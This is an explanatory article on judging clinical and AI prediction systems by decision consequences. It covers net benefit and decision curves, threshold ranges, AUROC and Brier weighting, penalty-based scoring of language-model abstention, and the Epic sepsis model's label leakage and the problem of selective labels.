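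The best option at each threshold on the horizontal axis is the one with the highest line. If the clinic had only the clinicians and the yes/no system, treating everybody would be best below a threshold of 3.1%, the system from 3.1% to 6.9%, the clinicians from 6.9% to 34%, and treating nobody above 34%. The lower limit is 3.1% because that is the share of patients cleared by the system who are ill, and a doctor with a lower threshold would want to treat even them. Among patients the clinicians treat, 34% are ill, which sets the upper limit because a doctor with a higher threshold wouldn't want to treat even those patients.

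The heights of a line at two different thresholds are not comparable, because net benefit sets the value of a true positive to 1 at every threshold, even if people with those thresholds would value it differently. The clinicians' line reweights the decisions they made, but clinicians with a 20% threshold would have treated fewer people, so comparisons with that line are fairest near the threshold they were using.

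Rousson and Zumbrunn show how much a fixed cut-off can reduce a model's net benefit. They used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years. Their fuller model had a higher net benefit than both defaults at thresholds from about 15% to 50%. They then turned it into a yes/no test, using the cut-off that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, about 31%. The test's net benefit quickly fell below that of one of the defaults as the threshold moved away from 31%. A company that sells a system with only yes/no answers has chosen one cut-off for all its customers, whose thresholds may be quite different.

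In theory the curve for a model should never rise from left to right, so small bumps are usually noise. Drawing the curve from the same data used to build the model is a more serious problem. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of whom have the condition. The model can't predict anything, but on those patients it will typically have an AUROC of about 0.70, and its decision curve may make it look useful too. Analysts can avoid this by testing the model on new patients or by using cross-validation, which means repeatedly building the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

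*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) presents cost curves alongside decision curves. Cost curves use the same inputs but plot expected loss instead of net benefit.

### Choosing the range of thresholds first

A decision curve can cover every threshold from 0 to 100%, but only part of that range is relevant to any real decision. In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues describe how a urologist might find the relevant part for prostate biopsy. The urologist wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means a threshold of about 10%, though some colleagues might go as low as 6%. Below 5% a biopsy makes little sense, since that is about the prevalence among 70-year-old men in general, and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might agree to a biopsy only if their risk were at least 15%, but few would refuse one at a risk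 above 20%. The relevant range is therefore 5% to 20%, and the urologist doesn't have to choose a single threshold within it.

Analysts have to justify the range of relevant thresholds before they see the results. Someone who looked at the clinic's curves first could choose the range from 3.1% to 6.9% because the yes/no system is the best option there. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* lists recommending thresholds on the basis of the results as an error. Publishing a protocol that states the range in advance would make this harder.

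The lines can still cross within a reasonable range of thresholds. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, has a tutorial with data on 750 patients, 14% of whom have cancer. Family history is a statistically significant predictor of cancer in these data. But using it to select patients for biopsy beats both defaults only for thresholds between 13% and 20%, and the tutorial takes 5% to 35% as reasonable. It concludes that family history alone would help some patients and harm others, so doctors shouldn't use it to choose. That is sensible if a hospital won't ask each patient for a threshold, but one that did ask could, in principle, use family history only for the patients it helps.

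The range of thresholds to consider also depends on the decision. In the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues, a prediction model for prostate cancer is worse than biopsying everyone only at thresholds below 2% or 3%. Thresholds that low hardly matter for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. Skin biopsy is much safer, so such a low threshold is plausible, and the same curve could be a reason not to use the model.

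### Cases found, treatments avoided and the cost of asking

Differences in net benefit are usually small decimals, but they can be expressed as patient counts in two ways. At a 5% threshold, the yes/no system's advantage over the clinicians is 0.0029, which is equivalent to finding 2.9 more ill patients per 1,000 with no more unnecessary treatments. Multiplying the advantage by (1 − p)/p, which is 19 here, converts it to 55 fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 with no more missed illness. The 2019 guide recommends the second form when current practice is to treat everyone.

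The system would find ten more ill patients and treat 135 more healthy ones, so neither figure above describes what would happen. A hospital manager who took "55 fewer unnecessary treatments" literally and cut the treatment budget would have too little money for the extra treatments.

The calculations so far have left out the time and money it takes to use the system. The test trade-off is the number of times someone has to use a test or model for each additional true positive, after allowing for false positives, and it equals the reciprocal of the difference in net benefit. For the system at a 5% threshold, it is 1/0.0029, or about 345 patients. If the software runs by itself on data the clinic already has, 345 runs to find one more ill patient are probably worthwhile. If a nurse has to spend five minutes entering data for each patient, 345 patients take almost 29 hours, and the clinic might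 find more ill patients by using that time in another way.

*Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) does a similar calculation for patients with chest pain. Doctors must decide whether to perform cardiac catheterisation, which involves threading a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels, and the paper considers whether to add cholesterol to a model that already uses age and sex. At a 15% threshold, doctors would have to test the cholesterol of more than 300 patients to avoid one catheterisation, compared with about 25 at a 30% threshold. Even 300 cholesterol tests seem worthwhile, since the test is cheap and most patients have had one anyway, but 300 MRI scans would not be.

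An analyst can also include this cost in the curve by asking doctors how many tests they would do to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from net benefit. If the answer is 30, the subtraction is 0.033, a third of the highest net benefit possible in the imaginary clinic. In the Memorial Sloan Kettering tutorial, a blood marker is no longer the best option across the whole range after this amount is subtracted. Testing only the patients at intermediate risk, 45% of the total, reduces the subtraction to 0.015. The same approach would suit an expensive AI system that could change the decision for only some patients.

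### Why a curve falls below a default

It seems odd that a model with real predictive power could be worse than treating nobody. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains it by rewriting net benefit in terms of positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are ill. If s is the share of all patients who are flagged, then

NB = s/(1 − p) × (PPV − p)

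Net benefit is above zero exactly when the PPV is higher than the threshold. The yes/no system's PPV is 23%, so a doctor with a 30% threshold wouldn't want to treat the patients it flags, and the formula gives a net benefit of 0.35/0.7 × (0.229 − 0.3), or −0.036. To beat the other default, treating everyone, the share of ill people among unflagged patients has to be lower than the threshold.

For a model that gives probabilities, both conditions are checks on calibration. Every patient the model flags has a predicted risk at or above the threshold, so if the predictions are right, the share of flagged patients who are ill must also be at least that high, apart from chance. When the curve drops below a default, either chance is the cause or the predictions are wrong on one side of the threshold. A model that overestimates risk flags people who don't need treatment, which can make its net benefit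 lower than that of treating nobody, especially at thresholds above the prevalence. If it underestimates risk, it misses people who should be treated, and treating everybody can then have a higher net benefit, especially at low thresholds.

When researchers tested the Framingham model for cardiovascular disease on British patients, its net benefit was zero or negative at one widely used cut-off, while QRISK, a model developed in Britain, did better, according to the 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues. By Hoessly's condition, the share of people flagged by the Framingham model who developed the disease can't have been higher than the cut-off.

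Hoessly also splits the gap between PPV and threshold into two parts:

PPV − p = (average predicted risk of flagged patients − p) + (PPV − average predicted risk of flagged patients)

The first part is how far the average predicted risk of the flagged people exceeds the threshold, and the second is the calibration error among them. Suppose the clinic's risk model reported half the true risk for everyone. At a 10% threshold it would flag only 125 patients, with an average predicted risk of 24%, and 48% of them would be ill. The first part is 0.14 and the second 0.24, so the net benefit is 0.125/0.9 × 0.38, or 0.053. That is lower than the calibrated model's 0.061, even though the calibration error adds to the total. The loss comes from 125 patients with a 16% risk whom the model now puts at 8% and doesn't flag.

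The halved model still beats both defaults, and its AUROC hasn't changed. But it is now slightly worse than the clinicians, who score 0.055, so only a comparison with current practice would show that adopting it is a mistake.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Net benefit assumes that doctors act on every prediction. The risk model's score of 0.061 is correct only if they treat all 250 patients it flags and nobody else. The 2016 paper acknowledges that an anxious doctor might recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. A decision curve therefore describes a policy that doctors may follow only in part, and how closely they follow it has to be measured.

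The method also applies one threshold at a time to the whole sample, although thresholds differ between patients. A parent of young children may want a biopsy at a 5% risk, while an older man who dislikes medical procedures may not want one at 15%. The curve still works well if thresholds are unrelated to risk. In the chest-pain example, though, the patients who would accept catheterisation only at a risk of 35% or more are older and sicker, and so at higher risk. The point at 35% on the curve shows what would happen if everyone in the sample, including the young and healthy, had that threshold. A separate curve for each group of patients would be more informative, if the study is large enough.

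Averaging net benefit over groups can hide harm within them. Hoessly imagines 50 men and 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model gives ten men and 40 women a risk of 80%, and everyone else a risk of 20%. These predictions are correct on average, and the model's net benefit of 0.30 is higher than that of treating everyone or treating no one. But only 40% of the men it flags are ill, so it is worse for men than treating no men. Among the women it clears, 60% are ill, so it is worse for women than treating all women. Treating every woman and no man, without any model, would have a net benefit of 0.34.

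Every true positive counts the same, whether treatment saves the patient's life or makes no difference. Researchers can partly get around this by defining the condition narrowly. The prostate studies count only high-grade cancer as a positive, because finding a slow-growing tumour often doesn't help the patient. The definition could determine whether an AI system that finds more tumours of every kind has a positive net benefit. False positives all count the same too, though the 270th unnecessary treatment may do more harm than the first if it takes a place that an ill patient needed.

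A subtler mistake is to apply a threshold meant for one probability to a model that predicts another. Djulbegovic and colleagues distinguish the probability that a patient has a disease from the probability of the event that treatment is meant to prevent. In the heart-attack example, the 10% threshold applied to the risk of a heart attack and was calculated by dividing the side-effect rate by the relative reduction in risk (1%/10%). Suppose the drug treats a hidden condition that leads to a heart attack in half of untreated patients. A patient would need a 20% chance of having the condition to have a 10% risk of a heart attack. A system that detects the condition and a system that predicts heart attacks therefore need different thresholds for the same drug. Both thresholds would double for a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack.

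Accuracy also assumes that people act on the prediction and that all cases of the same kind matter equally, and it fixes the threshold at 50%, so these limitations are not a reason to go back to it. But a decision curve calculates what would follow from a set of decisions under those assumptions, which are easy to forget when looking at the graph.

### Whether the difference has to be significant

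The yes/no system's advantage at a 5% threshold is small, and another 1,000 patients could easily reverse it. With the overlap described earlier, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.0029 runs from about −0.010 to 0.015. For an advantage of this size, the clinic would need about 19,000 patients before it could expect the interval to exclude zero, and statisticians disagree about whether it should wait for that much data.

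In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues argue that the choice shouldn't depend on statistical significance. They compare it to choosing between two bus routes home. If the average journey was 30 minutes on one and 35 on the other, anyone in a hurry should take the faster route, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The clinic also has to choose, because it will have patients to treat tomorrow. On this view, a wide confidence interval bears on whether to gather more evidence, but it doesn't change which option is better to use in the meantime.

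Requiring statistical significance also favours whatever the clinic does now, which in this example is the option more likely to be worse.

The case for caution is that a hospital can't easily change systems. The 2008 paper by Vickers and colleagues accepted that doctors may reasonably want to be sure a model is unlikely to make outcomes worse before they give up a well-accepted practice. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, add that replacing the standard of care too early can have costs that a hospital never recovers, so a risk-averse decision-maker may want more data first. Cruz and Korthauer don't try to settle whether this caution is justified. Hoessly recommends showing confidence bands in either case.

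Cruz and Korthauer's Bayesian method gives the probability that one option is better than another, which is more useful here than knowing whether the difference is statistically significant. In the clinic, the probability that the system does better than the clinicians at a 5% threshold is roughly two in three. The method also avoids a problem with ordinary confidence intervals, which Cruz and Korthauer showed by testing a model on 500 heart-attack patients, 36 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. The ordinary intervals shrank to nothing as the threshold approached the highest risk the model gave anyone, because hardly any patients were left above it. This made the estimates look most certain where there was least evidence, whereas the Bayesian intervals stayed wide.

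Including the burden of switching in the calculation resolves part of the disagreement. If new software, retraining and disruption are equivalent to more than 2.9 ill patients per 1,000 treated while the system is in use, the clinic should keep its clinicians, and it doesn't need a significance test to decide that. If the clinic can switch back easily, the bus argument is hard to reject. The remaining disagreement is about values, specifically whether harm from a new system should count for more than equal harm from keeping the old practice.

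The same calculation can estimate the value of waiting for more evidence. Cruz and Korthauer use the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from knowing for certain which option is best before choosing. For the system and the clinicians at a 5% threshold, it is about 0.0014 per patient. With further research, a clinic with 1,000 patients a year could gain at most the equivalent of finding one or two more ill patients each year, which would hardly justify a study. A health service with a million such patients could gain up to about 1,400 a year, which could justify running the system silently alongside its clinicians and checking the cases where they disagree.

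## Scores that average over many cost settings

Net benefit requires someone to name a threshold or a range of thresholds. Many evaluations avoid this by reporting AUROC or the Brier score. Both can be read as averages over many thresholds, with weights that may have little to do with the decision someone has to make.

### What the two scores average

Averaging over thresholds requires a measure of loss that works at all of them. One option is to let the costs of the two errors always add up to 2 and let the threshold t determine the split. A missed illness (false negative, FN) then costs 2 × (1 − t), and an unnecessary treatment costs 2 × t:

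loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n]

At a 10% threshold the costs are 1.8 and 0.2, the same nine-to-one ratio as in net benefit. At 50% both costs are 1, so the loss is the share of patients who get the wrong decision.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. It equals the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, if doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches the threshold. The urologist's range of 5% to 20% therefore gets only 15% of the weight. The imaginary clinic's risk model has a Brier score of 0.066, compared with 0.09 for predicting 10% for everybody. For yes/no answers, the Brier score is the error rate, so it has the same faults as accuracy.

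AUROC uses different weights. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, draw on a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand. For a calibrated model, it amounts to

AUROC = 1 − average loss / [4 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)]

where the average uses the model's own predictions as the thresholds. For the clinic's risk model, the calculation looks like this:

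| Threshold | Share of patients with this predicted risk (weight) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.018 |
| 6% | 25% | 0.058 |
| 16% | 12.5% | 0.088 |
| 40% | 7.5% | 0.100 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.080 |

The average loss is 0.046, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Half of the patients have a predicted risk of 1%, so half of the weight falls on a 1% threshold, at which doctors would treat everybody. Another model with different predictions for the same patients would have different weights. Hand objects that the relative cost of missing a cancer then depends on the model instead of on anyone's judgement.

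### A higher AUROC with fewer cases caught

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI coding agents improve a model that predicts which US flights will leave late. They took two of the resulting models, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, and calculated how well each would work for a team that receives a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and can review only the highest-scoring ones.

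| Cases reviewed each month | Caught, AUROC 0.7695 | Caught, AUROC 0.7471 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 |

A team that can review 5,000 cases would catch 41 fewer with the model that has the higher AUROC. If a miss costs $100 and a false alarm $10, that team would lose about $4,500 a month by using it, while a team that can review 100,000 cases would gain almost $28,000. Different costs would change these amounts but not which model is better for each team, because with a fixed number of reviews, each extra case caught also means one fewer false alarm. The 5,000 reviews cover only the top 0.5% of cases, but AUROC depends on the ranking of all of them.

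Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call the example illustrative. It assumes that only the share of positives differs from the benchmark, and they chose and scored both models on the same flights. But one such example is enough to show that a model with a higher AUROC doesn't always catch more cases.

Flores and colleagues treat limited capacity, such as a fixed number of intensive-care beds, as a separate kind of problem, because whether one patient gets a bed depends on the others. If capacity is known, the natural measure is how many cases a model identifies at that capacity. They consider AUROC suitable when capacity is unknown or varies from place to place.

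### Cost curves and Brier curves

A cost curve plots loss against the relative cost of false positives and false negatives. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* compares decision curves with a version of the cost curve that has the same horizontal axis, the threshold probability, but on which lower is better. At each threshold, this curve shows the lowest loss that any cut-off on the model's scores achieves in the test data. A Brier curve instead uses the threshold itself as the cut-off, as a doctor who took the predictions at face value would. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score.

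Loss on the Brier curve converts directly into net benefit:

NB = prevalence − loss / [2 × (1 − t)]

At a 10% threshold, the clinicians' loss is 0.081, which gives the net benefit of 0.055 calculated earlier. At any single threshold, the model with the lowest loss therefore also has the highest net benefit, so an analyst can use either curve to compare models.

The gap between the cost curve and the Brier curve is the loss due to poor calibration. For example, one version of the clinic's risk model reports half the true risk for everyone. At a 10% threshold, its loss is 0.070 with the best cut-off, but would be 0.085 if doctors believed its predictions. Over all thresholds, the gap raises its Brier score from 0.066 to 0.074. A hospital that saw a wide gap could correct the probabilities before paying for a new model. The comparison paper recommends adding an equivalent line to decision curves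 to show the net benefit under perfect calibration.

The choice of curve matters when averaging over thresholds. Net benefit gives finding an ill patient the same value at every threshold, while Brier loss treats a missed illness as less harmful as the threshold rises. The Brier assumption is closer to the truth for prostate biopsy. Older men may need a higher threshold because they have fewer years to gain from finding a cancer and are more likely to have complications. But to fit the Brier curve exactly, the harm of a missed cancer would have to fall by the same amount as the harm of an unnecessary biopsy rises, and there is no particular reason why it should. The paper therefore advises working out how harmful each error is for the actual decision before combining thresholds.

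### When to average

An average is useful when people disagree about the threshold or the evaluator doesn't know it. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but the recommended risk threshold varies between 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss only over the plausible range, here 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. Its Brier score was the worst, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the plausible range, however, its average loss was about 18% lower than theirs, so choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have meant rejecting the best model for this decision.

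This kind of average is rare in practice. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes/no classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% reported a Brier score.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, use average net benefit to build a model as well as to judge one. Their method searches for a simple points system that maximizes net benefit averaged over thresholds chosen in advance. This average makes sense only if finding a case is worth the same at every threshold.

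Even over a narrow range of thresholds, the option with the better average can be worse at the threshold a clinic uses. Between 3% and 10%, the clinic's yes/no system has a slightly lower average loss than the clinicians, 0.0725 compared with 0.0737. But as their net benefits showed, a clinic that uses a 10% threshold would be wrong to switch. An average is unnecessary if the clinic knows its threshold or if one option is best across the whole range. It matters only when the curves cross, and then choosing the option with the best average means accepting a worse result for some patients. An evaluator who looks at the curves first can at least see which patients those are.

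### Language models that can say "I don't know"

A language model serves many people with different tolerances for mistakes, but most benchmarks score it at a single confidence threshold for answering. Accuracy in effect sets that threshold at zero. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the best policy is to guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

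Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a threshold t in the prompt. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (their preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 at 90%. The penalty is the same odds weight used in net benefit, with answering in place of treatment and a right answer in place of an ill patient.

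A model that abstains can then overtake a more accurate one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On its own, the model got 49% right and 44% wrong. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers disagreed. This reduced right answers to 42% and wrong ones to 14%.

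| Threshold | Penalty | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.47 | −0.84 |

The first two rows are published scores, and the other two follow from the shares of right and wrong answers. The check removes seven right answers per 100 questions and prevents 30 wrong ones, so it raises the score once the penalty exceeds 7/30, a threshold of 19%. As with net benefit, the score is above zero only if the share of given answers that are right exceeds the threshold. With the check, 75% of the given answers are right, so the model is no better than one that always says "I don't know" at a 75% threshold, and much worse at 90%.

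The prompts in this comparison didn't mention any scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that prompts should state the rule, because the model can then guess or abstain depending on the penalty. With the rule stated, a version of the check helped all four leading models they tested, even when errors carried no penalty, so a developer could adopt it without losing accuracy. They concede that users rarely state a threshold, so prompts without one are closer to real use. The scheme also treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, although overstating a lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it.

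A model may also abstain more without adjusting to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four small open models at three stages of training. At a 75% threshold, all twelve versions scored worse than if they had always abstained. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The leading models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more at higher thresholds, so this may be a weakness of small models. It is still a reason to test several thresholds before crediting a model with good judgement.

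Separate software can apply the threshold instead, using the model's estimate of whether its answer is right. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a 50% threshold when Moon calibrated the estimates on the test questions themselves, but it did worse than that line at 75% when the calibration used a different set of questions.

### Which benchmarks have changed their scoring

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench for software and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. In a 2026 paper, they still found that the vast majority of popular evaluations score answers only as right or wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) reports that none of the benchmarks it reviews rewards abstaining.

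Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which implies a 50% threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates systems that search documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for an error, which implies an 80% threshold. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. *BAS* (2026) applies the t/(1 − t) penalty to a model's stated confidence, to judge how well that confidence would serve users with different attitudes to risk.

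*VB* (2026), a benchmark on what is visible in images, gives 0.25 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. A right answer earns points equal to the model's stated confidence, so one given with 70% confidence earns 0.7. A model would therefore never score lower by claiming certainty in every answer than by reporting its doubts.

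## Test data shaped by the people already deciding

The measures described so far compare a system's answers with an answer key. In hospitals and courts, that key usually comes from records of past cases, and the people who handled those cases influenced what the records contain. A doctor who suspects an illness orders tests, and a model can use the order as a sign of the illness. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. When a treatment works, the patient avoids the predicted outcome, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. A score based on such records can greatly overstate or understate what the system would add.

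### Alerts that come after the doctor has noticed

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that supplies many hospitals with patient-record software, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Once doctors suspect it, they order blood cultures and lactate tests and start antibiotics. All of this goes into the record, and the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment. Researchers call it label leakage when a model's inputs contain clues to the answer that don't exist yet at the time a prediction would be useful.

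Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time and counted a score of 6 or more, the hospital's own threshold, as an alert. They then repeated the test with earlier cutoffs.

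| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria. Before any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same share as among all stays.

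The last row may be too strict. The first sign was most often a lactate test, and a doctor who has ordered one may still be unsure, so an alert then could speed up antibiotics. But even when Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was only 0.55.

The choice of cut-off probably explains some of the disagreement between studies of this model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, and Kamran and colleagues note that hospitals that counted all predictions found strong performance. Late alerts were also common in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), where half of the alerts in sepsis cases came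 after sepsis had occurred.

### Less data or less help from doctors

Leakage could explain the drop, but so could the dearth of information in the record early in a stay, when prediction would be harder for any model. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In all five, Epic's model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before the sepsis criteria were met, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before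 treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

The simple model never used orders, so its drop of 0.09 is a rough estimate of the effect of having less and earlier data. Epic's model dropped by 0.15, and its reliance on what doctors had done may account for the other 0.06. The split is rough partly because nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's suspicion. Kamran and colleagues conclude that both causes probably contributed. The exact split matters to the developer because removing orders from the inputs would fix only one of the causes. A hospital can decide whether to switch the alerts on without knowing it, since the model was no help before treatment, whatever the cause.

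### How many missed cases the model caught

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other Michigan researchers published an earlier test of the same model. It covered about 38,000 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time when a clinician intervened. The developers had thus trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

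The Michigan team also checked which patients had received antibiotics in time (before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards). Healthcare Innovation reports that the model flagged 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, 60% of whom got timely antibiotics. These figures are enough to fill in a table like the one used earlier to count changed decisions.

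| Patients with sepsis | Model flagged | Model didn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in time | 660 | about 1,025 |
| No antibiotics in time | 183 | about 684 |

Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, clinicians treated about two-thirds in time, and the model flagged one-third. Among the roughly 867 patients whom clinicians had not treated in time, the model flagged 183, or 21%. Most news reports instead used 7%, which is 183 as a share of all 2,552 patients. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, writes that the model caught 7% of the patients clinicians missed, which makes it seem to have caught only a third as many of them as it did.

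Most of the model's correct alerts would still have been redundant, because 78% of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged got timely antibiotics. The alerts couldn't have prompted that treatment, since the researchers had excluded stays in which staff might have received them. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or about 7,000. About one in eight of those stays involved a patient with sepsis, but only about one in 38 involved a patient with sepsis who didn't get timely antibiotics.

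Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Counting those patients is the right way to judge the model's contribution, but the count depends on the low threshold. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms and probably fewer extra patients identified, so Epic can't claim both advantages at once. At most 183 patients could have benefited, since an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

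According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded to the 2024 study by citing research in hospitals that used the model. The reported results included a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, which found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Sound evidence of better outcomes would count for more than a poor AUROC, but whether the evidence is sound depends on what the hospitals compared the model with.

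### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The original model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients before they met the criteria.

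The small drop is good evidence that the new version doesn't depend on clinicians having noticed sepsis first. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system. An alert could save at most that much time, and some of those patients may not have needed treatment so early.

The results leave out some of the patients who developed sepsis fastest. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, so the model can't give useful warning for patients who develop sepsis in that hour before their count is back. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases.

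False alarms are still common. At the same threshold, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay. To find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours, staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts.

The old results also still matter because more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the original version in August 2025, when 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists medication and procedures among the new version's inputs, so a hospital that trains the model on its own records could reintroduce the leak. It should repeat the test on predictions made before the first order.

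### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Sepsis-3 counts patients as having an infection only if they had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, the study therefore excludes any sepsis that clinicians never treated. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with untreated sepsis, but if the model flagged one of them, the study would count the correct alert as a false alarm and overlook the clinicians' mistake.

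This is an example of selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only if the earlier decision-maker took a certain action. The standard example is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can find out whether the defendant reoffends only if the judge sends them home.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 300, and a model predicts who would reoffend if released. The last two columns of the table show two possibilities for the jailed defendants.

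| | Released | Jailed, possibility A | Jailed, possibility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts reoffending, correctly | 70 | 180 | 80 |
| Model predicts reoffending, wrongly | 70 | 20 | 120 |
| Model predicts no reoffending, correctly | 490 | 60 | 40 |
| Model predicts no reoffending, wrongly | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The model is right about 80% of the released defendants. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 80% under possibility A and 68% under B, but the court's records would be identical in both cases. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 56%, if it were wrong about every jailed defendant, to 86%, if it were right about all of them. Collecting more records from the same judge wouldn't narrow that range.

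To decide whether to follow the model, the court needs to know only about the decisions the model would change. The model would jail 140 people whom the judge released, and the records show that half of them reoffended. It would also release 100 people whom the judge jailed, and the records contain no outcome for any of them. Of those 100, 40 would reoffend under possibility A and 60 under B. If the model's purpose is to keep fewer people in jail, the case for using it may depend on this group.

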